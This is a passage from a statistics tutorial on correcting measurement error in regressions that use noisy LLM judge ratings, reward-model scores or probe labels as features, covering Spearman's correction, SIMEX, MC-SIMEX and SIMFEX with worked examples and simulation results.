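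The damage also depends on how noisy the regressor is. If the true σ_U² were 0.1 instead of 0.5, doubling it would only raise the corrected coefficient from 1 to 1.11. In the main example, 200 pairs of ratings give σ̂_U² a standard error of about 10%. Two standard errors either way is a range of 0.4 to 0.6, which gives corrected coefficients from 0.91 to 1.11. With 50 pairs, the corrected coefficient ranges from 0.83 to 1.25. Keogh and White say that the confidence interval should reflect this uncertainty, for instance by bootstrapping (repeating the whole analysis, including the noise estimate, on resampled data).

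### When the reliability may be close to zero

The worst results occur when the estimated reliability can land near zero by chance. Li and Ni found this with two measures of how hard an image is for a neural network to learn: the size of the network's prediction error early in training, and how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates. They averaged each measure over two training seeds, then calculated the correlation between the two measures within each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, using about 500 images per class. They then applied Spearman's 1904 correction, which divides the observed correlation by √(ρ_X ρ_Y), where ρ_X and ρ_Y are the reliabilities of the two measures. The corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes, which is impossible for a real correlation, and the largest was about 24,000.

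Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error of the corrected correlation can be infinite even with separate seeds for the correlation and the reliabilities. It is infinite whenever an estimated reliability can fall in any small interval just above zero with probability roughly proportional to the interval's width. This is because the square of the corrected correlation is at least r²/t, where r is the observed correlation and t is one of the estimated reliabilities, and the average of 1/t over values of t down to zero is infinite. The problem is at least as serious for a regression slope, since its correction divides by the reliability itself instead of a square root. In practice, the problem is confined to small samples and low reliabilities, because the chance of an estimate near zero shrinks exponentially as the number of units grows.

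Their alternative is to correct only when the data can support it. They first test whether each reliability is significantly above zero at the 10% level, using the ratio MSB/MSW. If either test fails, they report the uncorrected correlation and say that they did not correct it. If both pass, they divide by upper confidence bounds for the reliabilities instead of the estimates, which makes the correction smaller, and they truncate any result beyond ±1.

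In simulations with 50 units, three replicates and a reliability of 0.2 for their average, the rule made no correction 87% of the time. Its mean squared error was 0.12, the same as with no correction, while Spearman's formula had an error in the millions. With 500 units, the rule made no correction only 12% of the time and reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.048. This caution is a drawback when the true correlation is high. With 50 units and a true correlation of 0.8, the rule's error was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for no correction and 0.29 for a different method that sets a minimum reliability.

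Li and Ni designed and tested the rule for correlations, but its first step carries over easily to a regression. Before running SIMEX, a researcher with replicates can test whether MSB/MSW is clearly above 1, and report the naive coefficient if it isn't. The corresponding second step is to use a value near the bottom of the confidence interval for σ_U², which gives a smaller correction. If the model includes a correlated control such as length, the first test is too lenient, because the correction then depends on the signal left in the score after accounting for length. The researcher should first regress the ratings on length and apply the test to the residuals.

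## Running SIMEX step by step

Cook and Stefanski (1994), in *Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models*, introduced SIMEX. Given an error variance σ_U², the method has six steps:

1. Fit the regression with the observed feature, W. This gives the naive coefficient.
2. Choose several added-noise levels, ζ. The usual choice is 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
3. At each level, make B noisy copies of the column, W + √ζ·σ_U·Z, drawing a new standard normal number Z for every item in every copy.
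4. Refit the regression on each copy and average the B coefficients.
5. Fit a curve, the extrapolant, to the averages and the naive coefficient (which belongs at ζ = 0).
6. Read the curve at ζ = −1.

The original error has variance σ_U² and the added noise has variance ζσ_U², so the total error variance in a noisy copy is (1 + ζ)σ_U². This is three times the original at ζ = 2 and zero at ζ = −1. SIMEX adds noise only to the column of scores, so the other columns stay the same and nobody has to rerun the judge or reward model on the texts. With B = 100, the procedure takes 401 ordinary regression fits.

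### A worked example

In the example from the earlier sections, β = 1, σ_X² = 1 and σ_U² = 0.5. With a very large sample, the average coefficient at level ζ is

b(ζ) = βσ_X²/(σ_X² + (1 + ζ)σ_U²) = 1/(1.5 + 0.5ζ).

At ζ = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 this comes to 0.667, 0.571, 0.500, 0.444 and 0.400. The researcher has these five numbers and must guess the value at ζ = −1, which we know to be 1. Spicker and colleagues list the three extrapolants in general use:

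- linear: a₀ + a₁ζ
- quadratic: a₀ + a₁ζ + a₂ζ²
- rational: a₀ + a₁/(a₂ + ζ)

For the linear and quadratic curves, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. When least squares fits them to these five levels, the value at ζ = −1 is always the same weighted sum of the five coefficients:

linear: b(0) + 0.6b(0.5) + 0.2b(1) − 0.2b(1.5) − 0.6b(2)
quadratic: 3b(0) − 0.4b(0.5) − 1.8b(1) − 1.2b(1.5) + 1.4b(2)

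The linear extrapolant gives 0.78. The quadratic gives 2.000 − 0.229 − 0.900 − 0.533 + 0.560, or 0.90. The rational curve matches b(ζ) exactly when a₀ = 0, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3, so it gives 1.00.

If σ_U² is 1 instead of 0.5, the five coefficients are 0.500, 0.400, 0.333, 0.286 and 0.250, and the quadratic gives only 0.75. The table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities. In every case, the true coefficient is 1 and the researcher supplies the correct σ_U².

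| Reliability of W | Naive | Linear | Quadratic | Rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.667 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.333 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The choice of curve also affects the coefficients on the other regressors. In the earlier example with response length as a control, quadratic SIMEX moves the quality coefficient from 0.56 to 0.81 (true value 1) and the length coefficient from 0.26 to 0.11 (true value 0). A researcher who used the quadratic curve but did everything else correctly would still report that the reward model favours long responses.

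### Why reading the curve at −1 works

The last step extrapolates to ζ = −1, which corresponds to adding noise with negative variance. Nobody can do that, but Stefanski and Cook (1993) justify the step in *Simulation-Extrapolation* by substituting ζ = −1 into the formula for a noisy copy. Then √ζ is the imaginary number i, and the noisy copy is W + iσ_U·Z.

Their simplest example has no regression in it. Someone wants to know μ², the square of an unknown number, but has only a noisy measurement W = μ + U, where U is normal with variance σ². The obvious estimate, W², is too large on average, because its expected value is μ² + σ². With added noise, the average over Z is

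E[(W + √ζ·σZ)² | W] = W² + ζσ².

If μ = 3 and σ² = 1, the expected values at ζ = 0, 1 and 2 are 10, 11 and 12. They lie on a straight line that reaches 9, the right answer, at ζ = −1. Adding the imaginary noise directly leads to the same place:

(W + iσZ)² = W² + 2iσWZ − σ²Z².

Z averages zero and Z² averages one, so the middle term disappears and W² − σ² remains. Its expected value is exactly μ².

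The argument extends from squares to any sufficiently smooth function. The total error is now U + iσZ, and Stefanski and Cook call the imaginary noise iσZ "anti-measurement error". The total error averages zero, and so does its square, since σ² − σ² = 0. Stefanski and Cook prove that every higher power averages zero too. A sufficiently smooth function is a sum of powers, so its expected value with this total error is the same as its value with no error.

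In linear regression, noise in W affects the slope through the variance of W, which is an average of squares. Ayub and Song (2021), in *Extrapolation Estimation for Parametric Regression with Normal Measurement Error*, give the resulting curve without any simulation:

b(ζ) = Cov(W, Y)/(Var(W) + ζσ_U²).

At ζ = −1 the denominator is Var(W) − σ_U², so the extrapolation gives the exact correction from the previous section. With linear regression and one noisy input, a researcher can skip the simulation and use the formula. SIMEX is useful for models that have no such formula.

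### What exactness requires

According to Stefanski and Cook, SIMEX is exact only if the researcher knows σ_U², the error is normal, the estimator is smooth and the extrapolant has the right shape. The previous section covered what happens when the assumed σ_U² is wrong.

How much normality matters depends on the model. In linear regression, only the variance of the error enters the curve above, so in large samples the error can have any shape. This agrees with Villarini, Treppiedi and Noto, who found that the shape made little difference to the slope. In Poisson regression, a model for counts, the average outcome is an exponential function of X, and the average of an exponential depends on the whole distribution of the error. According to Ayub and Song, Koul and Song proved in 2014 that SIMEX is not robust to non-normal error in general, although many papers say it is. *Nonparametric simulation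 extrapolation for measurement error models* (2021) extends the method to non-normal errors. This could suit judges that rate in whole numbers from 0 to 10, whose errors can't be normal.

Smoothness here means that the estimator has a convergent power series. The least-squares slope doesn't have one, because it divides by a variance that can be zero for some complex values of the data, so SIMEX is exact for linear regression only in large samples. The function μ/(1 + e^(−μ)), which appears in the equations for logistic regression, doesn't have one either. Stefanski and Cook still tried quadratic SIMEX on it, with 25,000 simulated datasets per condition, and it had less bias than both the naive estimate and the jackknife, an older method of reducing bias, at every noise level they tested. Smoothness therefore seems to be the least worrying condition in practice, and the shape of the curve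 is a much bigger problem.

### Why the quadratic undercorrects

A quadratic has a constant second derivative, but the true curve bends more sharply as the noise disappears. In the worked example, the second derivative of b(ζ) is 0.03 at ζ = 2, 0.15 at ζ = 0 and 0.50 at ζ = −1. The fitted quadratic has a second derivative of 0.07 throughout, so it falls below the true curve as ζ approaches −1. A good fit to the simulated points does not guarantee an accurate extrapolation, since this quadratic is within 0.003 of all five coefficients but still misses the true value by 0.10.

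Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, measured the undercorrection in linear and logistic regressions, with 5,000 simulated datasets per scenario. They estimated the error variance from replicates and used the quadratic extrapolant. SIMEX had a median bias of −19% and was clearly biased whenever the reliability was below 0.8. In data on pregnant women, where a single blood pressure reading had a reliability of 0.6, regressing a marker of kidney function on blood pressure gave a naive coefficient of 1.18. Dividing by the attenuation factor raised it to 2.04, while SIMEX raised it to 1.67.

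Nab and Groenwold conclude that SIMEX is the worse method for this purpose. For linear regression, though, their result is mainly evidence against quadratic extrapolation, since the rational curve has no such bias in large samples.

In a linear regression with one regressor, quadratic SIMEX with the five standard levels can multiply the naive coefficient by at most 1.82, as long as the assumed σ_U² is no larger than Var(W). If a score has a reliability of 0.2, its coefficient needs to be multiplied by 5, so quadratic SIMEX cannot fully correct it.

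Overstating the noise variance can therefore offset the quadratic's undercorrection. If the researcher in the worked example supplies a σ_U² of 1, twice the true value, the quadratic returns 1.08. This is closer to the truth than the 0.90 it returns with the correct variance, so a plausible result is not evidence that the noise estimate was right.

The rational extrapolant avoids the undercorrection but is harder to fit, because its three parameters must be estimated from about five noisy points, and small errors in those points can distort the fit. Hardin, Schmiediche and Carroll (2003), in *The simulation extrapolation method for fitting generalized linear models*, describe it as often less stable than the quadratic. Their software switches to the quadratic, with a warning, when the rational fit fails.

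Nab and Groenwold mention a fourth-degree polynomial as another way to reduce the bias. In the worked example it gives 0.98, but its weights on the five coefficients are as large as 45. With 1,000 responses, B = 100 and an ε with variance 1, simulation error alone would give the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.09, compared with 0.004 for the quadratic.

### Logistic regression

Many outcomes in language-model research are yes/no, such as whether a model refused a request, and researchers usually analyse them with logistic regression. Ayub and Song show why logistic regression has no simple exact curve. They take the function that the regression maximises and average it over the added noise, which removes the need to simulate, and then try to set ζ to −1. This works for Poisson regression and gives a formula that a computer can maximise directly. For logistic regression, the average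 is an integral over a normal distribution with variance ζβ²σ_U², which is negative at ζ = −1, so no such distribution exists.

The researcher therefore has to approximate the curve from its values at ζ ≥ 0. For a general regression with one parameter fitted by least squares, Ayub and Song show that the true curve has the form

b(ζ) = β + c₀(ζ + 1)/(c₁ + c₂(ζ + 1) + c₃(ζ + 1)² + …),

where the constants depend on the model and the data. Keeping only the first two terms of the denominator gives the rational extrapolant. Expanding the fraction as a series in ζ + 1 gives the linear and quadratic ones. All three are approximations that get worse further from ζ = −1, while every simulated point is at least one unit away. When the error is small, all of them do well. *Measurement Error in Nutritional Epidemiology* (2020) states that the bias left by even a linear extrapolant is of order σ_U⁴, so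 halving a small error variance cuts the remaining bias to about a quarter.

Nab and Groenwold's simulations suggest that the table for linear regression is also a fair guide to logistic regression when effects are modest. At a reliability of 0.33, their logistic SIMEX estimates were 45% to 48% too small, and the table implies 46%. Quadratic extrapolation does well when the measurement is more reliable. Stefanski and Cook used data on 1,615 men from the Framingham Heart Study to relate heart disease to the logarithm of blood pressure, averaged over two readings with a reliability of about 0.83. The naive slope was 3.37, quadratic SIMEX gave 3.81, and a specialised method known to be optimal in large samples under certain conditions gave 3.85.

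### How many copies and which noise levels

The number of copies, B, controls how much randomness the simulation adds. In the worked example with 1,000 responses, the coefficient from a single noisy copy at ζ = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.015 around the average for that level. Averaging 100 copies reduces this to 0.0015. The quadratic extrapolation then magnifies the errors at the four levels to about 0.004 in the final estimate, which is small compared with the sampling error of 0.04.

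A larger B is worthwhile when comparing several SIMEX results. Nab and Groenwold reran their blood pressure analysis with error variances drawn from the range 37 to 59. The estimates should have risen steadily with the assumed variance, but random simulation error hid the pattern. Using the same random draws of Z in every run would also help, because most of the simulation error would then cancel out of the comparison.

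A wider range of noise levels makes the quadratic undercorrect more, because the curve has to fit points farther from ζ = −1, where it is evaluated. With five equally spaced levels, the worked example gives 0.93 if ζ runs from 0 to 1, 0.90 if it runs to 2, and 0.85 if it runs to 4. A narrower range increases the simulation error, because the curve must extend further relative to the spread of its points. Stopping at 1 instead of 2 roughly doubles this error, though a larger B can make up for that. Stefanski and Cook recommend a range of 0 to 2 and found no clearly better choice in their simulations.

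Ayub and Song suggest about 20 equally spaced levels across this range as a rule of thumb. *Addressing Confounding and Continuous Exposure Measurement Error Using Corrected Score Functions* (2024) uses the standard four levels with B = 100. Extra levels make the coefficient plot more informative, but they do not stop the quadratic from undercorrecting.

### Standard errors

The standard error from the naive regression is too small for a corrected coefficient. Stefanski and Cook's method estimates the right one from the fits that SIMEX has already made. At each noise level, the researcher averages the squared standard errors from the B refits and subtracts the variance of the B coefficients around their mean. The researcher then fits an extrapolant to these differences and evaluates it at ζ = −1 to estimate the variance of the SIMEX coefficient.

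Extrapolated to ζ = −1, the average squared standard error estimates the variance that the coefficient would have had with an error-free input. The variance between copies comes entirely from the added noise, which is imaginary at ζ = −1, so this variance is negative there. Subtracting it therefore adds the measurement error's share. In the worked example with 1,000 responses and an ε with variance 1, these two parts of the variance are 0.0010 and 0.0015. The standard error is √0.0025, or 0.050, compared with 0.030 for the naive coefficient.

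Those figures assume exact curves. If the researcher uses quadratics for both the coefficient and the variance, the estimated standard error is about 0.038, while the true one is 0.041. In Stefanski and Cook's simulations, the method also understated the variance, though by less than the jackknife, which recomputes an estimate with some of the data left out. The two methods are related because leaving out j of n observations raises the variance of an average by the same factor as adding noise at ζ = j/(n − j).

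This standard error treats σ_U² as known. If σ_U² is estimated, Stefanski and Cook suggest bootstrapping the whole procedure, including the noise estimate. For example, if σ_U² comes from 200 separate responses that the judge rated twice, its standard error is about 10%. That uncertainty alone would give the exactly corrected coefficient a standard error of 0.05, and including it raises the total from 0.050 to 0.071. With 10,000 responses in the main regression, the total is still 0.052, almost all of it from the noise estimate. At that point, it is better to spend money on more replicates than on more responses.

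Neither method accounts for the bias from a wrong extrapolant. As the sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around a value that is too small. In Nab and Groenwold's linear regressions, the 95% bootstrap interval contained the true coefficient 90% of the time with 1,000 people and 53% of the time with 10,000. When the regressors explained three quarters of the variance in the outcome, the intervals were so narrow that only 15% contained the true coefficient.

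### Trading bias for variance

The one benefit of undercorrection is that the estimate varies less between samples. With 1,000 responses, the worked example's root mean squared error (a measure that combines bias and random error) is 0.33 for the naive coefficient, 0.11 for quadratic SIMEX and 0.05 for the exact correction. Almost all of the quadratic's error is bias, while the exact correction's error is all random. Only random error grows as the sample shrinks, so the quadratic has the lower error below roughly 80 responses. Nab and Groenwold likewise found a small advantage for SIMEX in small samples and at low reliability.

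The quadratic is also safer when the estimated reliability may be close to zero, as it was when Li and Ni obtained corrected correlations in the thousands. The same problem arises in genetics, where *Assessing the suitability of summary data for two-sample Mendelian randomization analyses* reports that SIMEX was more dependable than dividing by an estimated reliability. The limit of 1.82 times the naive coefficient explains much of this stability. But a stable estimate can be far from the true value, so the researcher should still test the reliability first, as in the previous section.

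### Software

The R package simex (documented in Lederer and Seibold, 2019, *SIMEX- And MCSIMEX-Algorithm for Measurement Error Models*) takes a fitted regression, the name of the noisy variable and the size of its error. By default it uses the four standard noise levels, B = 100 and a quadratic extrapolant. It handles linear and logistic regression and several more complex models, such as mixed-effects and survival models. The manual warns that the built-in rational extrapolant is numerically unstable, and recommends fitting with the default first and then changing the extrapolant with refit().

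The package takes the standard deviation of the error, σ_U, not its variance. In the worked example, the correct entry is 0.707. Entering the variance, 0.5, produces a corrected coefficient of 0.79 instead of 0.90, with no error message.

In Stata, Hardin and colleagues' simex command takes the variance as input or estimates it from replicates, and it offers bootstrap standard errors. Its defaults are a quadratic extrapolant and 50 copies per level. An option replaces the average of the copies with their median, which protects against a single refit that goes badly wrong. Bootstrapping is slower because it repeats every refit for each resample, but 199 resamples of 3,145 people took only about six minutes on a computer from 2003.

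For models that neither program supports, the six steps are easy to code by hand. *Does Timing Matter?* gives this as the method's main advantage, because SIMEX requires only refitting the model and no new mathematics. Code written for one noisy input needs changes to handle several, because the added noise must reproduce any correlation between their errors.

### Checking the result with a plot

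Both programs can plot the coefficient against ζ. The averages should lie on a smooth curve, and if they are jagged, B is too small. The researcher should fit linear, quadratic and rational curves to the same points and compare their values at ζ = −1. In the worked example, these are 0.78, 0.90 and 1.00. When the values differ this much, the researcher should report all three or justify choosing one.

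For linear regression, it helps to plot 1/b(ζ) instead. In the worked example the reciprocals are 1.5, 1.75, 2, 2.25 and 2.5, which lie on a straight line that reaches 1 at ζ = −1. The line stays straight when the model includes other error-free regressors. Fitting a straight line to the reciprocals gives the rational extrapolant's answer without its numerical problems, unless the coefficient is so close to zero that its reciprocal is unstable. For logistic regression, a nearly straight plot of reciprocals suggests that the rational curve is a good approximation.

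Replicates provide another point for the plot. Stefanski and Cook note that when W is the average of two measurements, using only one of them corresponds to ζ = 1, because it doubles the error variance. With K ratings per response, using a single rating corresponds to ζ = K − 1. The researcher can run the regression on each rating separately, average the K coefficients, and check whether the result falls on the simulated curve. If it doesn't, the likely cause is a mistake in σ_U², such as forgetting to divide by K or entering a variance where the program expects a standard deviation.

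None of these plots can show whether the original error was classical. SIMEX adds classical noise to whatever column it receives, so in a linear regression any data with the same Var(W) and Cov(W, Y) produce the same curve for a given σ_U². For example, if a judge overrates long responses, the plot can be smooth even though the corrected coefficient is wrong.

### Checking the procedure on simulated data

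It is also worth running the same code on made-up data for which the true coefficients are known. The data should resemble the real ones in sample size, type of outcome, and correlations between the regressors. For one noisy score and a set of error-free controls, the steps are:

1. Generate a true feature X with variance Var(W) − σ_U² and the same covariance with each control as W has. (Classical error doesn't change these covariances.)
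2. Generate the outcome from X and the controls, using coefficients of your choice. Set at least one control's coefficient to zero.
3. Add an error with variance σ_U² to X, and run the complete SIMEX procedure, including the standard errors.
4. Repeat with about 500 new datasets. Compare the average estimate with the true coefficient, and the spread of the estimates with the average reported standard error. Count how many of the 95% intervals contain the truth.

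A quick way to test the code is to run an example from Hardin and colleagues that has 500 observations and noise in two of the inputs. The true coefficients on those two inputs are 3 and 4, the naive estimates are 2.04 and 2.95, and quadratic SIMEX gives 2.76 and 3.89.

In the example with quality and response length, the quadratic curve would give average coefficients of about 0.81 and 0.11 in this check, where the true values are 1 and 0. The researcher should therefore expect a length coefficient of about 0.11 in the real data even if the reward model ignores length. The rational curve should give averages close to 1 and 0. If it does so without extreme estimates in individual datasets, it is the better choice for the real analysis.

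The researcher can also use the same code to see how far a wrong assumption would move the estimates, either by giving SIMEX an error variance that is 50% too high or by generating errors that grow with response length.

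## Correcting for yes/no features

Many of the features in these regressions take only two values, such as whether a judge labels a response a refusal, whether a probe's score exceeds a threshold, or whether a learned feature fires on a text. These features can't have classical error, because their error is related to the true value. If the true feature X is 1, the observed feature W is either right or too low, and if X is 0, W is either right or too high. The average error is therefore negative when X is 1 and positive when X is 0.

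Suppose half of all responses have a true value X of 1, and a judge's label W is correct for 90% of the 1s and 90% of the 0s. The error W − X is −1 for 5% of responses and +1 for another 5%, so its variance is 0.1. W has a variance of 0.25, the same as X, whereas classical error would have increased it. The naive slope is 0.8 times the true slope. A researcher who uses 0.1 as the error variance in the exact formula for classical error multiplies the naive slope by 0.25/(0.25 − 0.1) and gets 1.33 times the true slope. Estimating the error variance from two independent verdicts per response gives 0.09, and the corrected slope is still too large, at 1.25 times the true slope.

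### Adding error by flipping labels

Küchenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre (2006), in *A general method for dealing with misclassification in regression*, adapted SIMEX to this kind of error. Their method, misclassification SIMEX or MC-SIMEX, replaces the error variance σ_U² with a table of error rates, Π:

| | True 0 | True 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed 0 | specificity | 1 − sensitivity |
| Observed 1 | 1 − specificity | sensitivity |

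Sensitivity is the share of true 1s that the judge marks as 1, and specificity is the share of true 0s that it marks as 0. A researcher can estimate both from a validation sample.

Applying the same error process to the labels twice gives combined error rates of Π². MC-SIMEX extends this to fractional powers by randomly flipping the observed labels at the rates in Π^ζ, which brings the total error to Π^(1+ζ). At ζ = −1, the total is Π⁰, which means no errors. The refitting, averaging and extrapolation are the same as in ordinary SIMEX.

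For two classes the flipping rates have a simple formula. Let d = sensitivity + specificity − 1. Then

chance of flipping an observed 1 to 0 = (1 − sensitivity)(1 − d^ζ)/(1 − d)
chance of flipping an observed 0 to 1 = (1 − specificity)(1 − d^ζ)/(1 − d)

In the example d is 0.8, and both rates are 5.3%, 10%, 14.2% and 18% at the four standard levels of ζ. Mwalili (2006), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Correct for Misclassification Error*, shows that when the classes are balanced and the two error rates are equal, the slope in a linear regression is β times d^(1+ζ). With β = 1, the five coefficients are 0.800, 0.716, 0.640, 0.572 and 0.512. The quadratic extrapolant gives

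2.400 − 0.286 − 1.152 − 0.687 + 0.717 = 0.99.

A log-linear extrapolant, exp(a₀ + a₁ζ), gives exactly 1 because the logarithms of the coefficients lie on a straight line. The quadratic does worse when the labels are less accurate, giving 0.93 if the judge labels 80% of each class correctly and 0.78 if it labels 70% correctly.

With two classes, the fractional powers exist only if d is above zero, meaning that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. A judge that catches half of all refusals and wrongly flags 10% of other responses meets this condition, with d = 0.4. If d is zero, the labels contain no information about the feature. If d is negative, the labels are worse than chance, and the researcher should check whether someone swapped the codes.

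The condition is stricter with three or more classes. Suppose a judge sorts responses into low, medium and high, and sometimes confuses neighbouring classes but never low with high. Π then has no usable square root, because half of this error would have to move some responses from low to medium and others from medium to high, and applying it twice would move some from low to high. A small validation sample can easily contain no confusions between low and high by chance. In Lederer and Seibold's R package, check.mc.matrix() checks whether the powers exist, and build.mc.matrix() finds a similar table for which they do.

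### When the labelled sample has a different prevalence

Researchers often label equal numbers of 1s and 0s because a random sample would contain too few examples of a rare behaviour. A correction factor calculated from a balanced sample is wrong for the main data, even if the judge is equally accurate in both.

A linear regression on a single yes/no feature compares the average outcome of the observed 1s with that of the observed 0s. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome once we know X, this gives

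naive slope = β × (share of true 1s among observed 1s − share of true 1s among observed 0s).

In a balanced labelled sample with 90% accuracy, the shares of true 1s among flagged and unflagged responses are 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of 0.8. Suppose that only 5% of the responses in the main data are true 1s. Of every 1,000 responses, the judge flags 45 of the 50 true 1s and 95 of the 950 true 0s. Only 45 of the 140 flagged responses, or 32%, are true 1s, compared with 0.6% of the rest. The naive slope is therefore 0.32β, and dividing it by the labelled sample's 0.8 raises it only to 0.39β.

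MC-SIMEX does better because it flips labels in the main data, where the coefficients reflect the actual prevalence. But it still undercorrects badly when the feature is rare. The table shows this for a true coefficient of 1, a very large sample and the correct Π.

| Share of true 1s in the main data | Naive | Naive divided by 0.8 | MC-SIMEX, quadratic | MC-SIMEX, log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
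| 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

For this simple regression an exact correction is available. The researcher first estimates the true prevalence with the formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use to correct a judge's average verdict:

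prevalence = (share marked 1 + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here it gives (0.14 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 0.05. The researcher can then calculate the two shares of true 1s for the main data and divide the naive slope by their difference, 0.316, to recover β.

The exact correction needs a precise estimate of the specificity. With 200 labelled 0s, the standard error of a specificity of 0.9 is about 0.02. An estimate of 0.92 instead of 0.90 gives a corrected slope of 0.68, and an estimate of 0.88 gives 1.95. With 2,000 labelled 0s, errors of up to one standard error give slopes between 0.86 and 1.19. The method also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both samples. That assumption would fail if the labelled refusals were blatant and those in the main data were subtle.

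It may be easier to reduce the false alarms, which cause most of the bias when a feature is rare. At a prevalence of 5%, the naive slope is 0.97β for a judge that misses half of the true 1s but never raises a false alarm, and 0.34β for one that catches every true 1 but flags 10% of the 0s. If a stricter threshold lowers a probe's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises its specificity from 0.9 to 0.99, the naive slope at the same prevalence rises from 0.32β to 0.70β before any correction.

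### Controls, outcomes and standard errors

Mwalili tested MC-SIMEX on logistic regressions with 1,000 cases each, balanced classes, and a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. The true coefficient was 1. The naive estimates averaged 0.59, while the MC-SIMEX estimates averaged 0.93 with the quadratic extrapolant and 0.995 with the log-linear one.

Results were worse when the model also included an error-free control correlated with the feature. Both had a true coefficient of 1. The feature's estimated coefficient was 0.51 in the naive fit, 0.83 with the quadratic curve and 0.88 with the log-linear curve. The control's estimates were 0.84, 0.92 and 0.87 in the same order, so the quadratic was better for the control. As the labels get noisier, the control's coefficient levels off at the value it would have if the feature were left out of the model, while a log-linear curve keeps falling towards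 zero. Researchers can choose a different extrapolant for each coefficient, and should check the choice on simulated data.

MC-SIMEX can also correct a yes/no outcome. In a linear regression, random mislabelling of the outcome multiplies the slope by d (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), however common the outcome is. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity decides which responses are refusals, a true difference of 20 percentage points in the refusal rate is measured as 16. Logistic regression has no equally simple rule, but the same simulation works.

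Küchenhoff, Lederer and Lesaffre (2006), in *Asymptotic Variance Estimation for the Misclassification SIMEX*, give an example with errors in both the regressor and the outcome. They used tooth decay in a child's milk molar to predict later decay in the permanent molar next to it. Dentists judged the decay, and their error rates came from exercises in which an expert examined the same teeth. The naive coefficient was 1.20 on the log-odds scale. Correcting only the regressor raised it to 1.38, correcting only the outcome to 1.42, and correcting both to 1.64. The double correction assumes that the two sets of errors are independent, which is hard to defend if the same judge labels both the feature and the outcome.

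The validation sample also adds uncertainty to the corrected coefficient. In simulations by Küchenhoff and colleagues with 50 labelled cases per class and 80% accuracy, the log-linear estimates had a standard deviation of 0.27. Their standard error formula gave 0.27 when it included the uncertainty in Π and 0.23 when it did not. The jackknife-type method often used with SIMEX gave 0.19, and its estimates were too low even when Π was known exactly. The R package treats Π as known, so researchers who estimate it should bootstrap the validation sample along with the main data.

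Π can be estimated without a validation sample. *Regression on imperfect class labels derived by unsupervised clustering* (2019) applies MC-SIMEX to machine-made labels and estimates Π from the clustered data. This avoids labelling a validation sample, but the correction then depends on how accurately the clustering model estimates its own error rates.

### Cutting a noisy score into categories

MC-SIMEX suits features that really are yes/no, such as whether a response contains a refusal. Researchers also create yes/no features by applying a threshold to a continuous score, such as by labeling a response sycophantic if its rating is above 5. If the outcome depends on the underlying degree of sycophancy, the labeling errors are no longer random flips. Most of them involve responses close to the threshold, which differ little from those just across it.

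Suppose that X and U in the earlier example (β = 1, σ_X² = 1, σ_U² = 0.5) are normally distributed with mean zero. If the researcher cuts W at zero, the labels are right 80% of the time in each class. Among responses whose true X is above zero, the average X is 0.90 if the label is correct but only 0.37 if it is wrong. The error is therefore differential, meaning that it is related to the outcome even when the true category is known.

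The true difference in average outcome between the two categories is 1.60, and the naive estimate is 1.30. Random flips at the same rate would have reduced the estimate to 0.97. MC-SIMEX assumes random flips, so it overcorrects. With the correct Π and a quadratic extrapolant, it gives 2.01, which is 26% too high and further from the truth than the naive estimate.

It is better to add the noise before cutting the score. At each level of ζ, the researcher adds normal noise to W as in ordinary SIMEX, cuts the noisy score at the same threshold and refits the regression. In the example, quadratic extrapolation then gives 1.53. *Correcting for bias due to categorisation based on cluster analysis* (2023) uses the same idea for categories that come from clustering several noisy measurements. If the research question doesn't require a threshold, it is simpler to use the continuous score as the regressor.

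*A simulation-free extrapolation method for misspecified models* (Zhao and Wang, 2025) introduces SIMFEX, a variant for noisy scores that researchers cut into categories. SIMFEX transforms the scores to make them roughly normal, then uses replicates to estimate the error variance. From the fitted distributions, it calculates Π and the share of items in each true category. It then calculates how the average outcome in each observed category would change under Π^ζ, without simulating labels or refitting the regression, and extrapolates to ζ = −1 with a quadratic.

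Zhao and Wang compared SIMFEX with MC-SIMEX in simulations with 1,000 cases, five categories and an error variance 0.8 times that of the true feature, giving both methods the same estimate of Π. Across nine combinations of outcome model and score distribution, the 95% intervals from SIMFEX contained the true difference between the top and bottom categories 91% to 96% of the time, compared with 86% to 90% for MC-SIMEX. SIMFEX also had a lower root mean squared error in all nine combinations, although its bias was slightly larger.

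The better coverage may come from how the intervals were computed rather than from the new extrapolation method. The SIMFEX intervals came from a bootstrap that re-estimated Π each time, while the MC-SIMEX intervals used the jackknife, which Küchenhoff and colleagues had found makes intervals too narrow. Correction also did not always reduce the total error. The naive estimate had a lower root mean squared error than MC-SIMEX in all six settings with a yes/no outcome, and its error was about the same as SIMFEX's.

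SIMFEX also assumes that the observed category carries no further information about the average outcome once the true category is known. Zhao and Wang note that cutting a noisy score into categories can violate this assumption. In their main simulations, the outcome depended on the continuous feature, but the SIMFEX estimates were slightly too small, probably because undercorrection from the quadratic extrapolation outweighed the overcorrection from treating the errors as random flips. When they reduced the error variance to 0.2 times that of the true feature, SIMFEX overcorrected some of the differences between categories.

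## When the noisy score is itself a prediction

Standard SIMEX assumes that a score is the true feature plus noise, which can describe a judge whose ratings scatter around the right value. But a probe is trained to predict the feature, and good predictions have a different kind of error because they stay too close to the average. With some of these scores, SIMEX distorts a naive coefficient that was already correct.

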